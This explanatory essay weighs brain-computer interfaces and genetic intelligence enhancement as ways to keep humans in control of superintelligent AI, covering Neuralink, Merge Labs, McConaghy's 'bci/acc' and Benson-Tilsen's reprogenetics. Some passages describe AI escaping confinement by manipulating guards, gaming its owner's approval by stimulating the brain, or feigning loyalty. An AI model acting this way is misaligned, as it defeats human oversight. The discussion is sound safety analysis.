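Merging with AI would probably not keep humans in control. A direct link would let people give an AI orders faster, but it would not make the AI carry them out faithfully. An AI that never had to wait for a human could also still outpace people who had merged with one. People who favour merging mostly accept that machines will surpass human brains, and hope to merge with them before that happens.

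### The argument and its gap

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. AI will surpass people who have no direct link to it.
2. People who fall behind AI will lose their influence over the future.
3. A close enough link would make AI's abilities people's own.
4. So people who merge with AI will stay in control.

Premise 1 has already come true in games and much of mathematics. Premise 2 is less certain, because people often direct others who are cleverer than they are. A hospital board can dismiss a surgeon even if none of its members could do the surgeon's work. But the surgeon needs a salary and has to obey the law, and a superintelligent machine might not depend on people in these ways.

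The conclusion doesn't follow even if all three premises are true. Premises 1 and 2 imply that people without a link will lose control, but not that people with one will keep it. They will keep it only if the human half directs the machine half, the pair can compete with AI that has no human half, and the link arrives in time.

### Musk's version

In interviews for Wait But Why's 2017 article *Neuralink and the Brain's Magical Future*, Musk explained why he founded Neuralink. He expected that unless people found a way to merge with AI, it would leave them in the position of house cats, and he said even that would be a good outcome.

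He worried mainly that AI would be separate from people. If people can reach an AI only through a slow link, he argued, it will act on its own, and the more it is "other", the more likely it is to turn on us. With a fast link, the AI would be to the cortex what the cortex is to the limbic system. A person whose AI found an answer would feel that she had found it herself.

Musk also wanted to spread power widely. He thought one person with Superman's powers and Hitler's personality would be a disaster, but if everyone had the powers, people could keep each other in check. He imagined billions of people joined to AI, making decisions about the future together. He and Sam Altman had already helped found OpenAI, which was supposed to share its discoveries so that nobody could monopolise AI.

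When the article's author objected that a computer would still think far faster than its owner, Musk replied that more bandwidth was at least "directionally correct". According to Teslarati, he has also said that a fast interface "maybe solves the control problem".

MIT Technology Review complained that the 2017 article drew only "a dotted line" between crude recordings of the brain and the device Musk described. Erler and Müller find Musk's reason for merging with AI familiar, but they too find it much less clear how the merging would happen.

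In early 2026 Musk was still presenting Neuralink as a way for people to keep pace with superintelligent AI, according to Mint. By August he sounded less hopeful. He told more than 1,000 employees of Cursor, a coding company SpaceX had just bought, that AI models would become too capable for humans to control, according to the Bulgarian site Vesti.bg, which cites The Information. He concluded that SpaceX's AI division should build advanced AI before its rivals do. Landymore (2026), in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*, was unimpressed by this reasoning. It makes some sense if Musk hopes that an AI beyond human control would still follow its maker's principles, but that would depend on alignment and wouldn't require an implant.

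### Altman and Merge Labs

Altman, who runs OpenAI, uses "merge" much more loosely. In his 2017 essay *The Merge*, he wrote that it could mean electrodes in our brains or just a very close friendship with a chatbot. He called a merge "probably our best-case scenario" because he thought two species that both want to dominate the planet would come into conflict. He thought the alternative was for humans to be the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence, like the small program that starts a computer and is then no longer needed.

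Altman thought the merge had already begun because phones tell us what to do, social media feeds determine how we feel and search engines decide what we think. He admitted that he found the algorithms very hard to resist. His examples seem to weaken the case for merging as a way to keep people in control, since in each one people lost some control by getting closer to the machines. In a reply to the essay, Hudson (2017) also pointed out that the merge assumes the machines will want to bring us with them.

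Altman later co-founded Merge Labs to build a direct link. The company launched publicly on 15 January 2026 with $252 million from investors including OpenAI, Bain Capital and the video-game developer Gabe Newell, according to Observer's *Sam Altman’s Latest Startup Takes On Elon Musk’s Neuralink* (2026). Three of the six founders are researchers. Mikhail Shapiro works at Caltech, and Tyson Aflalo and Sumner Norman had helped set up Forest Neurotech, a nonprofit that worked on reading the brain with ultrasound. The other three are Altman, Alex Blania and Sandro Herbig. Blania and Herbig are executives at Tools for Humanity, another of Altman's companies.

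OpenAI was the largest investor in Merge Labs' seed round, at a valuation of $850 million, according to *OpenAI secures largest stake in $250 million Merge Labs seed round* (Gülen, 2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI invests in Merge Labs* reports that how much OpenAI invested is unknown. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) describes Altman as a founder "in a personal capacity" and promises to work with Merge on AI models for science. OpenAI's chief executive is therefore a founder and board member of a company that OpenAI has funded.

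Merge wants to avoid putting implants into brain tissue. It plans to connect with neurons through molecules instead of electrodes, and to send and receive information by methods such as ultrasound. It says it is thinking "in decades rather than years".

By October 2026, Merge had still not said what medical or commercial uses its interface would have, according to Infobae's *Exingeniero de Neuralink lanzó startup que compite con empresas de chips cerebrales* (2026). It had also gained a rival with the same origins, Bridge Neurotech, which Will Biederman launched with $13.5 million to build a wearable ultrasound device. Biederman had founded Forest Neurotech with Aflalo and Norman. *The pieces are finally in place* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Bridge will license its chips from Butterfly Network.

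Before the split, the Forest team used ultrasound to detect brain signals linked to hearing in people with head injuries. This is encouraging for a wearable device, but ultrasound readings are slow and coarse, so it is still far from the fast two-way link that Musk's argument depends on.

### McConaghy's plan

The most explicit plan comes from Trent McConaghy, an entrepreneur who used to build AI tools for chip design. He wants to speed up the development of brain-computer interfaces and get them to millions or billions of people, an approach he calls "bci/acc", short for brain-computer interface accelerationism. He gave his reasons in an early 2024 interview, The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 222*. He said that superintelligence was perhaps three to ten years away and might respect our rights about as much as we respect those of ants. He thought a slowdown would fail if even one developer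 kept going, and that a superintelligent AI could escape any confinement by manipulating the people guarding it.

He would start with products that people might buy anyway, such as glasses that use scalp sensors to send silent text messages. He expects users to keep demanding more bandwidth until some of them accept implants. Each person would then have a computer as a "co-processor" for the brain. It might begin with a tenth of the brain's power and eventually become a thousand times more powerful than the brain. When the body died, the person would carry on in the computer.

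That ending makes McConaghy's plan a strange way to keep humans in control. He wants some of the intelligences of the far future to have a human history, and his plan might achieve that even if no living human is in charge of anything. That would not be enough for someone who wants flesh-and-blood people to keep making the decisions.

### Why a link doesn't align the machine

Musk's comparison with the limbic system and the cortex assumes that an AI closely connected to a brain would serve it. The cortex does spend much of its time satisfying the limbic system's desires, but the two evolved in the same body, and both die if it does. Connecting a computer to a brain by cable doesn't make the computer depend on its owner's survival. The cortex also often overrules the limbic system, as when people refuse dessert or sit still for an injection. In a merged mind, the human would be in the limbic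 system's position, with desires that a much more intelligent AI might or might not satisfy.

McConaghy proposes to train the computer to be loyal. Developers already train AI models partly by having people rate answers and adjusting the models to give more of the answers people like. He would use a similar method inside one person's head, with the brain giving the computer constant feedback. The computer would gain power only as the link between them gained bandwidth, so the brain could keep it under control from the beginning.

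This is better than Musk's version because it gives the link a role in alignment. But a brain can't supply much feedback. If people can express about 10 bits per second, as Zheng and Meister estimate, sixteen hours of nonstop feedback would come to 576,000 bits. A computer that made a million decisions a day would get about half a bit for each, and even a yes or no takes one bit. Managers who can't review everything hire people who share their aims and check a sample of the work. The owner of a co-processor could do the same, but only if the machine were already aligned.

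A worse problem arises if the computer can write to the brain as well as read from it. A system trained to win someone's approval might learn to produce it directly, by stimulating the neurons that make her feel satisfied. Someone who rates answers on a screen can be fooled by a clever answer, but the computer can't change her rating by stimulating her brain.

A reply to the online post *We have to Upgrade* makes a simpler objection. It would be unwise to give an AI we don't trust read-write access to our brains, and an AI that was trying to help would gain little from a link because it would already understand us very well through ordinary speech. This oversimplifies a little, since trust comes in degrees and a link might help to build it. But anyone who hopes a link would build trust needs to explain what the AI would learn from the link that it couldn't learn from conversation.

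Musk's hope of spreading power doesn't depend much on implants. Billions of people can already use AI on their phones. If the AI runs on a company's computers, the company can still change it or switch it off, even when people connect to it through an implant.

### The cost of waiting for a human

Even if the AI merged with a person always did what the person wanted, the pair might still lose to an AI with no human part. Jim Rutt, McConaghy's interviewer, compared the merged system to a skateboard and the standalone AI to a Lamborghini, and suggested that linking AI to people might tame only the skateboard.

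Suppose an AI can do a job alone in 10 seconds, and a person linked to it needs 5 seconds to approve one important decision. With approval, the job takes 15 seconds, or one and a half times as long. If the AI becomes ten times faster but the person doesn't, the job takes 1 second without approval and 6 seconds with it, or six times as long. In financial trading or cyberwarfare, the side that stops asking for approval may well win, so even people who would rather stay involved will be under pressure to step aside.

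McConaghy accepts that linked people could lose this race. But he argues that humans currently control nearly all the resources, so people with co-processors would start with far more money and equipment than an independent AI. People without implants also have that advantage while it lasts. Governments could use it to require human approval for important decisions. That law would then keep people in control, and it would work equally well whether they used a keyboard or an implant.

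Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, think trying to keep up with AI is "doomed". On the book's website, *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?* compares enhanced people to cyborg horses. A cyborg horse as fast as a racing car is possible in principle, but nobody using the technology of 1908 could have built one to compete with the Model T, even by starting twenty years before the car went on sale.

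Yudkowsky and Soares give some reasons similar to Bostrom's, including that screens already get information into the brain very well. They add that if scientists began to work out how the brain stores knowledge, AI researchers might use the half-understood results before anyone had finished the interface. They also doubt that a finished interface would be enough, because a person might use it to run ten computers at once, but an AI could run a million and run them ten thousand times faster.

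That last point is the hardest to answer, because better implants don't remove the problem. The comparison with horses is less convincing about control. Cars outran horses and riders, yet people stayed in charge of cars, which have no aims of their own. So being slower than a machine isn't enough to lose control of it. The machine must also pursue something its owner doesn't want, as Yudkowsky and Soares expect superintelligent AI to do. They still favour making people smarter, hoping that smarter people could find a way out of the danger.

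### What happened to chess teams

Chess is a test case for whether people can stay useful to a much stronger machine. The computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. For some years afterwards, a person working with a chess program (a pair sometimes called a "centaur") could still beat a program playing alone. In a 2005 online tournament open to any mixture of people and computers, two amateurs with ordinary computers won, beating grandmasters who had chess programs of their own. The amateurs were especially good at deciding which positions their programs should examine more deeply.

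Rutt told McConaghy that teams kept this advantage for about 18 years, which would mean until about 2015. The figure is rough, and the human contribution probably faded gradually. Programs are now so strong that, as Rutt says, one running on a phone could probably beat Magnus Carlsen, the best player of recent years.

A human partner can become useless as a chess program improves, even if his own skill stays the same. Suppose the program chooses the wrong move in 10% of difficult positions. Its partner corrects 60% of these mistakes but also wrongly overrules 5% of the good moves. In 1,000 difficult positions, he corrects 60 mistakes and spoils 45 good moves. If a correction gains as much as a spoiled move loses, the team is better off with him. But if a new version of the program makes mistakes in only 2% of positions, he corrects 12 and spoils 49 good moves. He stops being useful once the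 program's error rate falls below about 8%.

He could respond by overruling the program only when he was very sure. The team would then play almost as well as the program, because he would rarely overrule it. He would still have the final say on every move, but his control would be in name only.

The human player working with a chess program became useless because his judgement was worse than the program's. A faster link wouldn't have helped, because naming a chess move takes about five bits and the two could always exchange moves easily. This is some evidence against the claim that bandwidth would keep people relevant.

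People might remain useful for longer outside chess, where the rules are fixed and the whole board is visible. McConaghy's first company built software that designed circuits automatically, but engineers kept rejecting the designs because they would never work in the real world. The company kept adding constraints, then found it better to let engineers guide the software. He thinks people still know a great deal about the world that nobody has written down for machines. Rutt agreed that this kind of partnership might last for a while, but warned that the speed of computers might shrink the 18 years to 1.8.

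The comparison with chess also leaves out the choice of goals. A human-AI chess team has one goal, winning, so whichever partner finds better moves should choose the moves. In politics, people disagree about what to aim for, and an AI's skill at reaching goals doesn't entitle it to choose them. Someone could accept all of an AI's advice about how to build a railway and still decide whether to build it. The chess result is therefore a stronger reason to doubt that people will stay useful than to doubt that they can stay in charge, though they would be in charge of machines whose work they could no longer check.

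### Whose idea was it?

A fast link would give the machine half a way to influence the human half. Rutt pointed out that most successful hackers get in by manipulating people, and that an AI able to stimulate neurons would have a much more powerful tool than words. McConaghy replied that if the co-processor really is part of you, it makes no sense to say that it hacks you, but he admitted that it might only be pretending to be part of you. He expects the computer half to insist that it is you whether or not this is true, so its claim would not be evidence.

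In Musk's version, the person experiences the AI's answers as her own. A woman with such a link might be deciding whether to let her AI manage her savings when a good argument for doing so occurs to her. If she had read it on a screen, she would have known it came from the AI and might have asked a friend about it, but she would have no particular reason to be suspicious if it felt like her own idea.

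The more closely a person merges with an AI, the harder it is for them to supervise it. Engineers could make the implant mark everything that came from the AI, perhaps with a faint sound, so that the user could check it. But the user would then be back to treating the AI as a separate adviser, which Musk wanted to get away from.

A link that only reads the brain would be safer but wouldn't remove the problem altogether. OpenAI expects AI to interpret what Merge's users intend from limited and noisy signals, so the AI would have to guess some of what they mean. Casey Harrell's speech decoder sometimes produces fluent sentences he didn't mean, and he can correct them because he sees them on a screen. A device that passed a user's intentions straight to an AI agent would need a similar check, and each check would take time.

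### Arriving too late

Musk said in 2017 that it would be bad to develop superintelligence too far ahead of a merged interface. So far, AI has advanced faster than brain interfaces. In July 2019 he hoped to put Neuralink's devices in people the following year, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's plan to merge with AI* (2019), but the first patient didn't receive one until January 2024.

Of Altman's two companies, OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, while Merge is planning over decades. If both schedules are roughly right, people will have to keep control of very capable AI for many years without Merge's help.

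McConaghy's plan also requires much of humanity to take part. According to Infobae, only about a hundred people have received an implanted brain-computer interface in clinical trials. If that number doubled every year, it would take about 23 years to reach a billion.

Devices that don't need surgery could spread much faster. Biederman says he started Bridge for this reason, since people don't want brain surgery. But these devices also have the least bandwidth, and McConaghy expects people to need something more invasive eventually. AI might speed up the work on interfaces, as OpenAI hopes it will for Merge, but AI capable enough to speed it up a lot would already be the kind that people wanted the interfaces to help them deal with.

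A long enough pause in AI development would solve the timing problem, but some supporters of merging have ruled that out. Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* argues that strict limits on AI would require unprecedented surveillance and coercion, and predicts that humanity will "roll the dice" instead. It presents the fusion of people and machines as one of the breakthroughs we will need to keep our grasp on the world, which may be true but doesn't mean the technology will arrive any sooner.

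### Could brain data help to align AI?

More modestly, brain recordings might help teach AI systems to understand the world as people do. The Foresight Institute, which funds work in this area, has invited proposals to train AI models to match human brain activity. It also wants to support simplified emulations of the brain and secure interfaces for working with AI.

To match a model to a brain, researchers can record someone's brain activity while she reads a story, then run the same story through the model. They adjust the model until its internal activity predicts hers, while making sure it still does its normal job. They hope that a model that represents things more as people do will also behave more as people would in new situations.

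Foresight says that models informed by neuroscience already show benefits for robustness and alignment. The evidence is better for robustness. For example, image-recognition systems that imitate the early stages of the visual cortex are somewhat harder to fool with small changes to a picture. This is useful, but an AI can process images as we do and still have aims we would hate.

A good test would compare two copies of a capable model, one trained with brain recordings and the other with ordinary human ratings that cost the same to collect. Researchers would then put both in unfamiliar situations where cheating was rewarded. If the first copy cheated less, it would have learned something from the recordings that the second had not learned from the ratings. This might happen if the recordings captured a person's unease about a plan before she could explain it. But they would also capture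 her envy and anger, so someone would still have to decide which reactions the model should learn from.

Interfaces might also help people trust each other. The reply to *We have to Upgrade* suggests that American and Chinese leaders could use them to prove they were telling the truth about an AI treaty. Today's most capable implants decode attempted movement and speech, and reliably detecting lies would require a very different device. Even with such a device, the treaty would need inspectors, because a leader could be sincere and still not know what her country's laboratories were doing.

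## Should AI wait until humans are smarter?

Waiting would probably help only if governments could hold AI back for decades, because no known method could greatly raise human intelligence sooner. Enhanced people might use that time to solve alignment, but some might also work on the AI that the halt is supposed to prevent. Most supporters of the idea prefer genetic enhancement to brain implants.

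### Halt AI, then enhance people

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares doubt that enhanced people could keep pace with AI, but hope they could make AI safe. They want governments to shut down frontier AI development first. Many enhanced researchers would then have years or decades to work out how to build a superintelligence with the right aims.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that alignment is solvable but that today's researchers can't tell a real solution from one that only looks right. Many alchemists were similarly sure they were close to turning lead into gold, and couldn't tell from their own thinking that they weren't. Scientists usually survive such mistakes and try again, but a badly aligned superintelligence might kill everyone before anyone could correct the mistake.

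Yudkowsky and Soares point out that Einstein worked out general relativity from a few clues, long before satellite clocks made its effects obvious. They hope that people a step or two smarter than Einstein would notice when they were rationalising, and would stop expecting ideas to work when they won't.

This hope is as much about judgement as intelligence, and Einstein is a mixed example. He spent his last thirty years on a unified theory of physics that never worked. Someone cleverer might avoid that kind of mistake, or might find better arguments for a favourite theory.

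Yudkowsky and Soares argue against asking AI to solve alignment instead of waiting for smarter humans, because an AI able to do so would already be dangerous and researchers couldn't check its answer. They describe humans as "pre-aligned" because even very intelligent people share most of the emotions and motives of everyone else. They accept that an enhanced group might try to seize power, but think this risk is manageable if the members are visibly altruistic from the start, become more intelligent slowly, and work in a well-designed institution.

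They call the plan very uncertain and want governments to explore others too. People who dislike enhancement, they add, can still support the shutdown.

### One person in a trillion

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who proposed prosthetic connectivity, has the more precise target of many people whose cognitive abilities are seven standard deviations above the mean, a level he estimates one person in a trillion reaches. On the usual IQ scale, where a standard deviation is 15 points, that is an IQ of 205. The chance that such a person exists among eight billion people is about 1%.

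No IQ test can measure a score that high, and nobody knows whether intelligence follows a bell curve so far from the average. The number is best read as "probably cleverer than anyone who has ever lived". Benson-Tilsen chose it because he thinks alignment involves philosophical problems that people alive today can't solve within a few decades. He wouldn't aim higher because larger changes to the brain would add risks.

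Benson-Tilsen, who writes online as tsvibt, prefers reprogenetics, which would let parents choose genes for their future children. Researchers have compared many people's genes with their test results, and can combine the small effects of many genes into a score that explains about 12% of the variation in intelligence. Benson-Tilsen calculates that raising this score by ten standard deviations would raise intelligence by about a third as many standard deviations, or 50 IQ points.

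That is about halfway to his target. If the children of average parents gained 50 points and still varied as much as people do now, about one in 8,000 would reach seven standard deviations. The plan therefore needs better genetic scores, exceptional parents or very many children.

Other estimates are higher. *The case for radically enhancing humanity* cites a calculation by Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman that ten rounds of embryo selection could raise IQ by up to 130 points. Each round would involve choosing the best of ten embryos and using its stem cells to make ten more.

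Both estimates go far beyond the evidence. Genes that each add a fraction of a point in ordinary people might not keep adding up in a child who had nearly all of them. Scientists also can't yet reliably give an engineered cell the chemical markings on its DNA that a healthy embryo needs, which Benson-Tilsen considers the main obstacle.

### Why supporters prefer genes to implants

Benson-Tilsen's main reason is that researchers can learn which genes matter without understanding how the brain works, because billions of people already have different genes and different abilities. In an *FAQ* on whether AI will arrive too soon for reprogenetics to help, he points out that an implant designer who tried a new connection might wait a year for results from one person.

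Reprogenetics can shape a child's brain from the start of its development, while an adult's brain has already lost many long-range connections and much of its flexibility. Reprogenetics also has a much larger market, because the same methods could reduce the risk of disease and many parents already use IVF.

The reading list in *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, from If Anyone Builds It, shows the same preference. It has seven works on genetic engineering before birth and one on brain-computer interfaces, labeled "speculations".

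Implants would have advantages if they worked. Unlike an embryo, an adult can agree to the operation and doesn't have to grow up first. Her doctors can switch the device off if it harms her, and engineers can improve the next version after seeing how she does.

Implants fit Yudkowsky and Soares's safety conditions better than genetic enhancement does. Yudkowsky and Soares want to start with people who are visibly altruistic. An institution could choose a 40-year-old researcher with a long record of honesty and concern for others, but it can't know whether an embryo will grow up to be altruistic.

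An implant would also avoid much of the dispute over eugenics, because an adult who chooses one for herself isn't deciding who will be born. In *New cause area*, TsviBT (2026) asked effective altruists to support reprogenetics. A commenter, huw, replied that reopening the subject would drive away people whose communities had suffered under eugenics. TsviBT answered that he opposes eugenic policies and wants to leave the choice to individual parents.

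But today's implants fall far short of the million connections that Benson-Tilsen thinks strong amplification would need. He says he would probably switch to adult enhancement if it had a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

### Would smarter people make AI safer?

In *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), Benson-Tilsen, writing as tsvibt, argued that human intelligence amplification (HIA) would reduce existential risk from AI, meaning the risk that AI causes human extinction or permanently destroys most of humanity's potential. Two months later, in *HIA and X-risk part 2*, he collected reasons to think the opposite. He still expects enhancement to help, though some of the objections make him hesitate.

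His shortest argument for enhancement is a "reversal test". Making everyone less intelligent surely wouldn't reduce the risk, he says, and it would be a strange coincidence if our present level were the safest possible. So making people more intelligent would probably reduce it.

The first step is less obvious than Benson-Tilsen suggests. A less intelligent humanity would struggle to align AI, but it would also take longer to build it. And the present level of intelligence might be special, because laws and institutions have adapted to people as they are. He raises the second point himself in the later essay.

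His better argument is that building safe AI takes more ideas than building dangerous AI. Developers can build a dangerous system by trial and error, but they might get only one chance to align a superintelligence, so they have to understand the problem in advance. Extra brainpower should therefore help safety work more than it helps the development of dangerous AI.

The same fact can also support the opposite conclusion. *Differential intellectual progress* points out that unfriendly AI requires only progress in AI, while friendly AI also requires a theory of how to make it friendly. Suppose developers need 20 years to build a superintelligence and safety researchers need 60 years to learn how to align it. If enhancement makes both groups twice as fast, they need 10 and 30 years. Superintelligence still arrives before researchers know how to align it, and there are ten fewer years to prevent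 that.

Enhancement looks much better during a halt in AI development than as a substitute for one. Without a halt, it would have to speed up safety research more than three times as much as AI development for safety research to finish first. During a complete halt, it would help even if it didn't favour safety research, because it would shorten the wait for a safe machine from 60 years to 30.

Enhanced people might also make a halt harder to enforce. Governments can find large data centres, but they can't easily find someone working out a new theory of intelligence on an ordinary computer. Benson-Tilsen calls this theoretical work "Blue" research, and calls scaling up proven methods with huge resources "Red" research. Blue research depends more on difficult ideas, so enhancement would probably speed it up more. Enhancement would help regulators less, because explaining a danger to politicians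 and negotiating a treaty take a long time however clever the people involved are.

Alignment research may also benefit less from smarter humans than AI development would. AI developers can try many ideas at once and quickly see which ones work. Alignment researchers often have to understand a long series of earlier failures before they can make progress, and they may learn little about a superintelligence from experiments on today's systems. Benson-Tilsen thinks alignment would gain mainly from a few extremely intelligent people, while AI development would also benefit from many people who were only somewhat smarter. If so, implants could at first help AI development more than alignment, because they would probably bring small gains in intelligence long before large ones.

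Enhanced people might choose not to build dangerous AI. Most AI developers don't want to kill everyone, and Benson-Tilsen hopes more intelligent ones would see the danger clearly enough to stop. If almost all of the smartest people warned against AI, others would also find it harder to dismiss them as ignorant.

A commenter on the second essay was doubtful, estimating that 11 million people had an IQ above 145 and that almost none of them were trying to reduce the risk from AI. Most of those people have probably never considered working on it, so this is weak evidence about what they would do if they did. A better reason for doubt is that many highly intelligent people know the arguments and still build frontier AI. Some disagree with them, and others think somebody else would build it anyway.

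Enhancement could also start new races to build AI. Companies might hurry to finish before enhanced people could overtake or stop them, and a government might do the same if a rival country kept an enhancement programme to itself.

Benson-Tilsen also worries that intelligence could grow without wisdom. He compares this to giving a three-year-old the strength of an adult but not the self-control. The first people to accept a risky enhancement might also be unusually reckless. He proposes making enhancement widely available, so that some people will happen to have both great intelligence and good judgement. But people with poor judgement would have access to it too.

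Finally, Benson-Tilsen hopes that enhancement would weaken the motive for building AI. If millions of geniuses were already curing diseases, there would be less reason to take the extreme risk of building it. He admits the effect is probably small, since many people who develop AI want money, power or status.

### Bostrom on the dangers of waiting

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom also expected enhancement to speed up work on both machine intelligence and its control. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a university's outline of the book's reasoning, gives as a reason to slow enhancement that it might itself lead to a dangerous superintelligence, and as a reason not to that it might help people solve the control problem first. The risk of a dangerous superintelligence is a weak reason to slow work on implants, which Bostrom thought unlikely to produce superintelligence.

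Whether faster progress is good also depends on what kind of danger people face. Bostrom distinguishes "state risks", which grow with the time spent in a situation, from "step risks", which come from moving into a new one. *State vs. step risk* gives asteroids as an example of a state risk, because the longer we go without a defence, the more likely an asteroid is to hit us. Building superintelligence is a step risk, because the danger depends on how well people have prepared by the time they build it. Waiting doesn't increase that danger.

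Suppose that building superintelligence today would carry a 20% risk of catastrophe, and that 50 years of preparation would cut this to 10%. If all other dangers together carry a 0.1% risk each year, waiting lowers the total risk from 20% to about 14%. If enhanced people could finish the preparation in 30 years, the total would be about 13%. But if the other dangers carry a 0.5% risk each year, waiting 50 years raises the total to 30%, and even a 30-year wait raises it to 23%.

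According to *Superintelligence 27*, Bostrom thought the state risks of the time before AI were low compared with the step risk of AI. If he was right, enhancement could make AI arrive several years earlier and still reduce the total risk, provided people used the remaining time much better.

A halt complicates this because someone could break it in any year. The danger of unauthorised AI would then grow with time, like the danger from asteroids. Enhanced people could reduce that danger by finishing the safety work sooner, or increase it by finding ways to build AI without a large data centre.

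Waiting also has a downside for people who are alive now. About 60 million people die each year, and a safe superintelligence might save many of them. Someone who cares only about present people, and thinks superintelligence would save all 60 million, should accept another year's delay only if it cuts the risk of extinction by about three-quarters of a percentage point (60 million out of eight billion). Someone who also cares about people who could live in the future should accept a much longer delay.

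The philosopher Nicholas Agar also objects to delay. He argues in *Don't worry about superintelligence* that it is rational to assume we will solve the control problem, and that fear of very improbable disasters shouldn't hold up the benefits of AI. That would be a good reason not to wait if disaster were very improbable, but Yudkowsky and Soares think it is likely.

### Would anyone be ready in time?

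The strongest argument for implants is that we wouldn't have to wait for a new generation to grow up, but developing a good enough implant could take just as long. Neuralink might fit its first healthy volunteer by 2030, but implants would not reach a million channels until about 2046 if channel counts grew at the pace of computer chips, or about 2099 if they grew at the historical rate for laboratory recordings. Researchers would then still have to find out which connections make people more intelligent.

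Reprogenetics is no faster. One estimate in the discussion of *HIA and X-risk part 2* is that $200 million to $1 billion could make strong enhancement technically possible within 5 to 10 years. Benson-Tilsen allows another 15 to 20 years for the children to grow up, noting that the mathematician John von Neumann was doing important work by about 20. By these estimates, if the work were funded today, the first enhanced researchers would start between 2046 and 2056. Another participant thought it would take two generations, or about 50 years.

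OpenAI could miss its March 2028 target for an automated AI researcher by 15 years and still finish before either kind of enhanced person was ready.

Benson-Tilsen accepts that reprogenetics would be almost useless if AGI arrived within 15 years, but he doubts anyone should be more than 80% confident that it will. He argues that today's systems got most of their abilities by copying human work and are still poor at producing new concepts. That argument was easier to believe before AI's recent proofs in mathematics, though it may still be reasonable for fields where results are harder to check than a proof.

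He also argues that a late solution is worth having even if AGI will probably arrive first. In his *FAQ* he imagines work that would make the world safe in 40 years instead of 50. It helps only if AGI would have arrived between those dates. If the chance of AGI each year is *h*, the probability of that is

(1 − *h*)⁴⁰ − (1 − *h*)⁵⁰

Benson-Tilsen gives the results for 5% and 10% a year. The table adds a lower and a higher rate.

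| Chance of AGI each year | Chance of no AGI within 25 years | Risk avoided by being ready in 40 years instead of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 60% | 8 percentage points |
| 5% | 28% | 5 percentage points |
| 10% | 7% | 1 percentage point |
| 20% | 0.4% | 0.01 percentage points |

Raising the chance of avoiding extinction by one percentage point would be a huge benefit. But the calculation assumes that AGI would otherwise kill everyone and that enhanced people would certainly prevent it. If they had only a one-in-ten chance of preventing it, every figure in the last column would be a tenth as large.

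If AGI has a 20% chance of arriving each year, it will more likely than not arrive within four years, which is closer to what OpenAI's plans suggest. At that rate, enhancement has almost no value. If a halt cut the chance to 2% a year, the same work would be worth about 8 percentage points. The value of enhancement therefore depends heavily on a halt. Yudkowsky and Soares agree, and say that making people smarter is not a plan for surviving 2028 or 2032.

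A halt may also need a longer-term plan, such as enhancement. Benson-Tilsen compares a pause without one to bailing out a leaking boat without repairing the hull. Because enhancement takes so long, this is a good reason to start some research on it before a halt begins. But a halt could also give researchers enough time to solve alignment without becoming any smarter.

### Who is paying for it

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money from the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and others, made "human self-enhancement and empowerment" one of its three special themes for 2026. It planned to give the theme $2 million to $4 million. Benson-Tilsen was one of the advisers recommending projects, though he had no final say. Applications closed on 8 July. The fund planned to announce its recommendations by the end of November and pay the grants by the end of March 2027, so any research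 from the round has barely begun.

That is very little money for the task, at most 2% of the estimated cost of reprogenetics given above. Merge Labs alone launched with $252 million, and Alphabet's planned spending for 2026 averages $4 million about every ten minutes.

Benson-Tilsen sees the shortage as an opportunity. He asks whether a donor or researcher would rather be the 3,000th person working on AI safety or the third trying to speed up enhancement. Being third is better only if there is something useful to do, and in *SFF’s HSEE grant round; human intelligence amplification projects I’d like to see*, he says he doesn't know how to accelerate work on brain interfaces.

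He would still like to fund studies of whether an interface could greatly raise intelligence, and tests that could detect a real gain. A few million dollars could pay for much of that work, but not for developing a new implant and testing it in people.

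## What could widespread enhancement do to power, freedom and human values?

Widespread enhancement could leave nearly everyone better off and still concentrate power, if the first people to get good implants used their lead to stay ahead. Implants that write to the brain could also give governments, hackers and manufacturers a way to change what people want. Today's devices are too crude for most of this, so these arguments assume that implants can greatly raise intelligence and that many people can get them.

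### Getting ahead and getting better

Some benefits of being smarter depend on being smarter than other people. Suppose 1,000 people apply for 100 university places, and the university picks those with the best test scores. If one applicant gets an implant that adds ten points to her score, her chances improve. But if all 1,000 get it, the same 100 people win places as if nobody had, even though every applicant has had brain surgery. Economists call a university place like this a positional good, because getting it depends on your rank.

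Other benefits don't depend on being smarter than other people. If an enhanced researcher finds a cure for Alzheimer's disease, the cure also helps people who have no implant. In many jobs, higher intelligence brings both kinds of benefit. A smarter lawyer wins more cases at her opponents' expense, but she also writes contracts with fewer mistakes.

Whether a race to get implants would be wasteful depends on how much of the benefit comes from being ahead of other people. Suppose two rival lawyers each consider an operation whose risks and costs are as bad as losing 3 points. Whoever is ahead gains 5 points, and whoever is behind loses 5. If only one has the operation, she ends up at +2 and her rival at −5. The rival does better to have it too, which puts both of them at −3. Each made a sensible choice, but both would have been better off at 0, with neither having the operation. If the implant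 also makes each lawyer's work 4 points more rewarding whatever the other does, both end up at +1 instead.

Strong amplification would probably bring large benefits of the second kind, since science and medicine have many unsolved problems. The worry about waste applies more to modest implants that mainly help people pass exams or win promotions.

### Early adopters and everyone else

The first enhanced people would probably be rich, well connected or chosen by a government, and might become the "sinister elite" that one of Vinge's reviewers feared. But a gap in implants would be easier to close than a gap in education. Someone who missed the first three models could buy the fourth and catch up in one operation. She might do better than the early adopters, who would have scars from earlier implants.

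Whether a lasting elite formed would therefore depend on what early adopters did with their lead. They could buy companies, patent the next implant, or persuade governments to restrict it to people like themselves. A secret military programme would be worse, because outsiders could neither buy the implant nor know they needed to catch up.

Making implants available to everyone would reduce the danger. A public health service could pay for the operations, which would be a good use of money if most of the gains benefited everyone.

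Even people who could afford an implant might not want one. Erler and Müller think pressure to accept surgery is most likely in armed forces, where soldiers have to obey orders. They describe American and Chinese military interest in faster decisions and silent communication between soldiers, as well as more ambitious proposals to suppress pain and fear. They think such pressure is less likely in civilian life for the foreseeable future, though some Chinese schools have already tried headbands that are supposed to show teachers how well pupils are paying attention.

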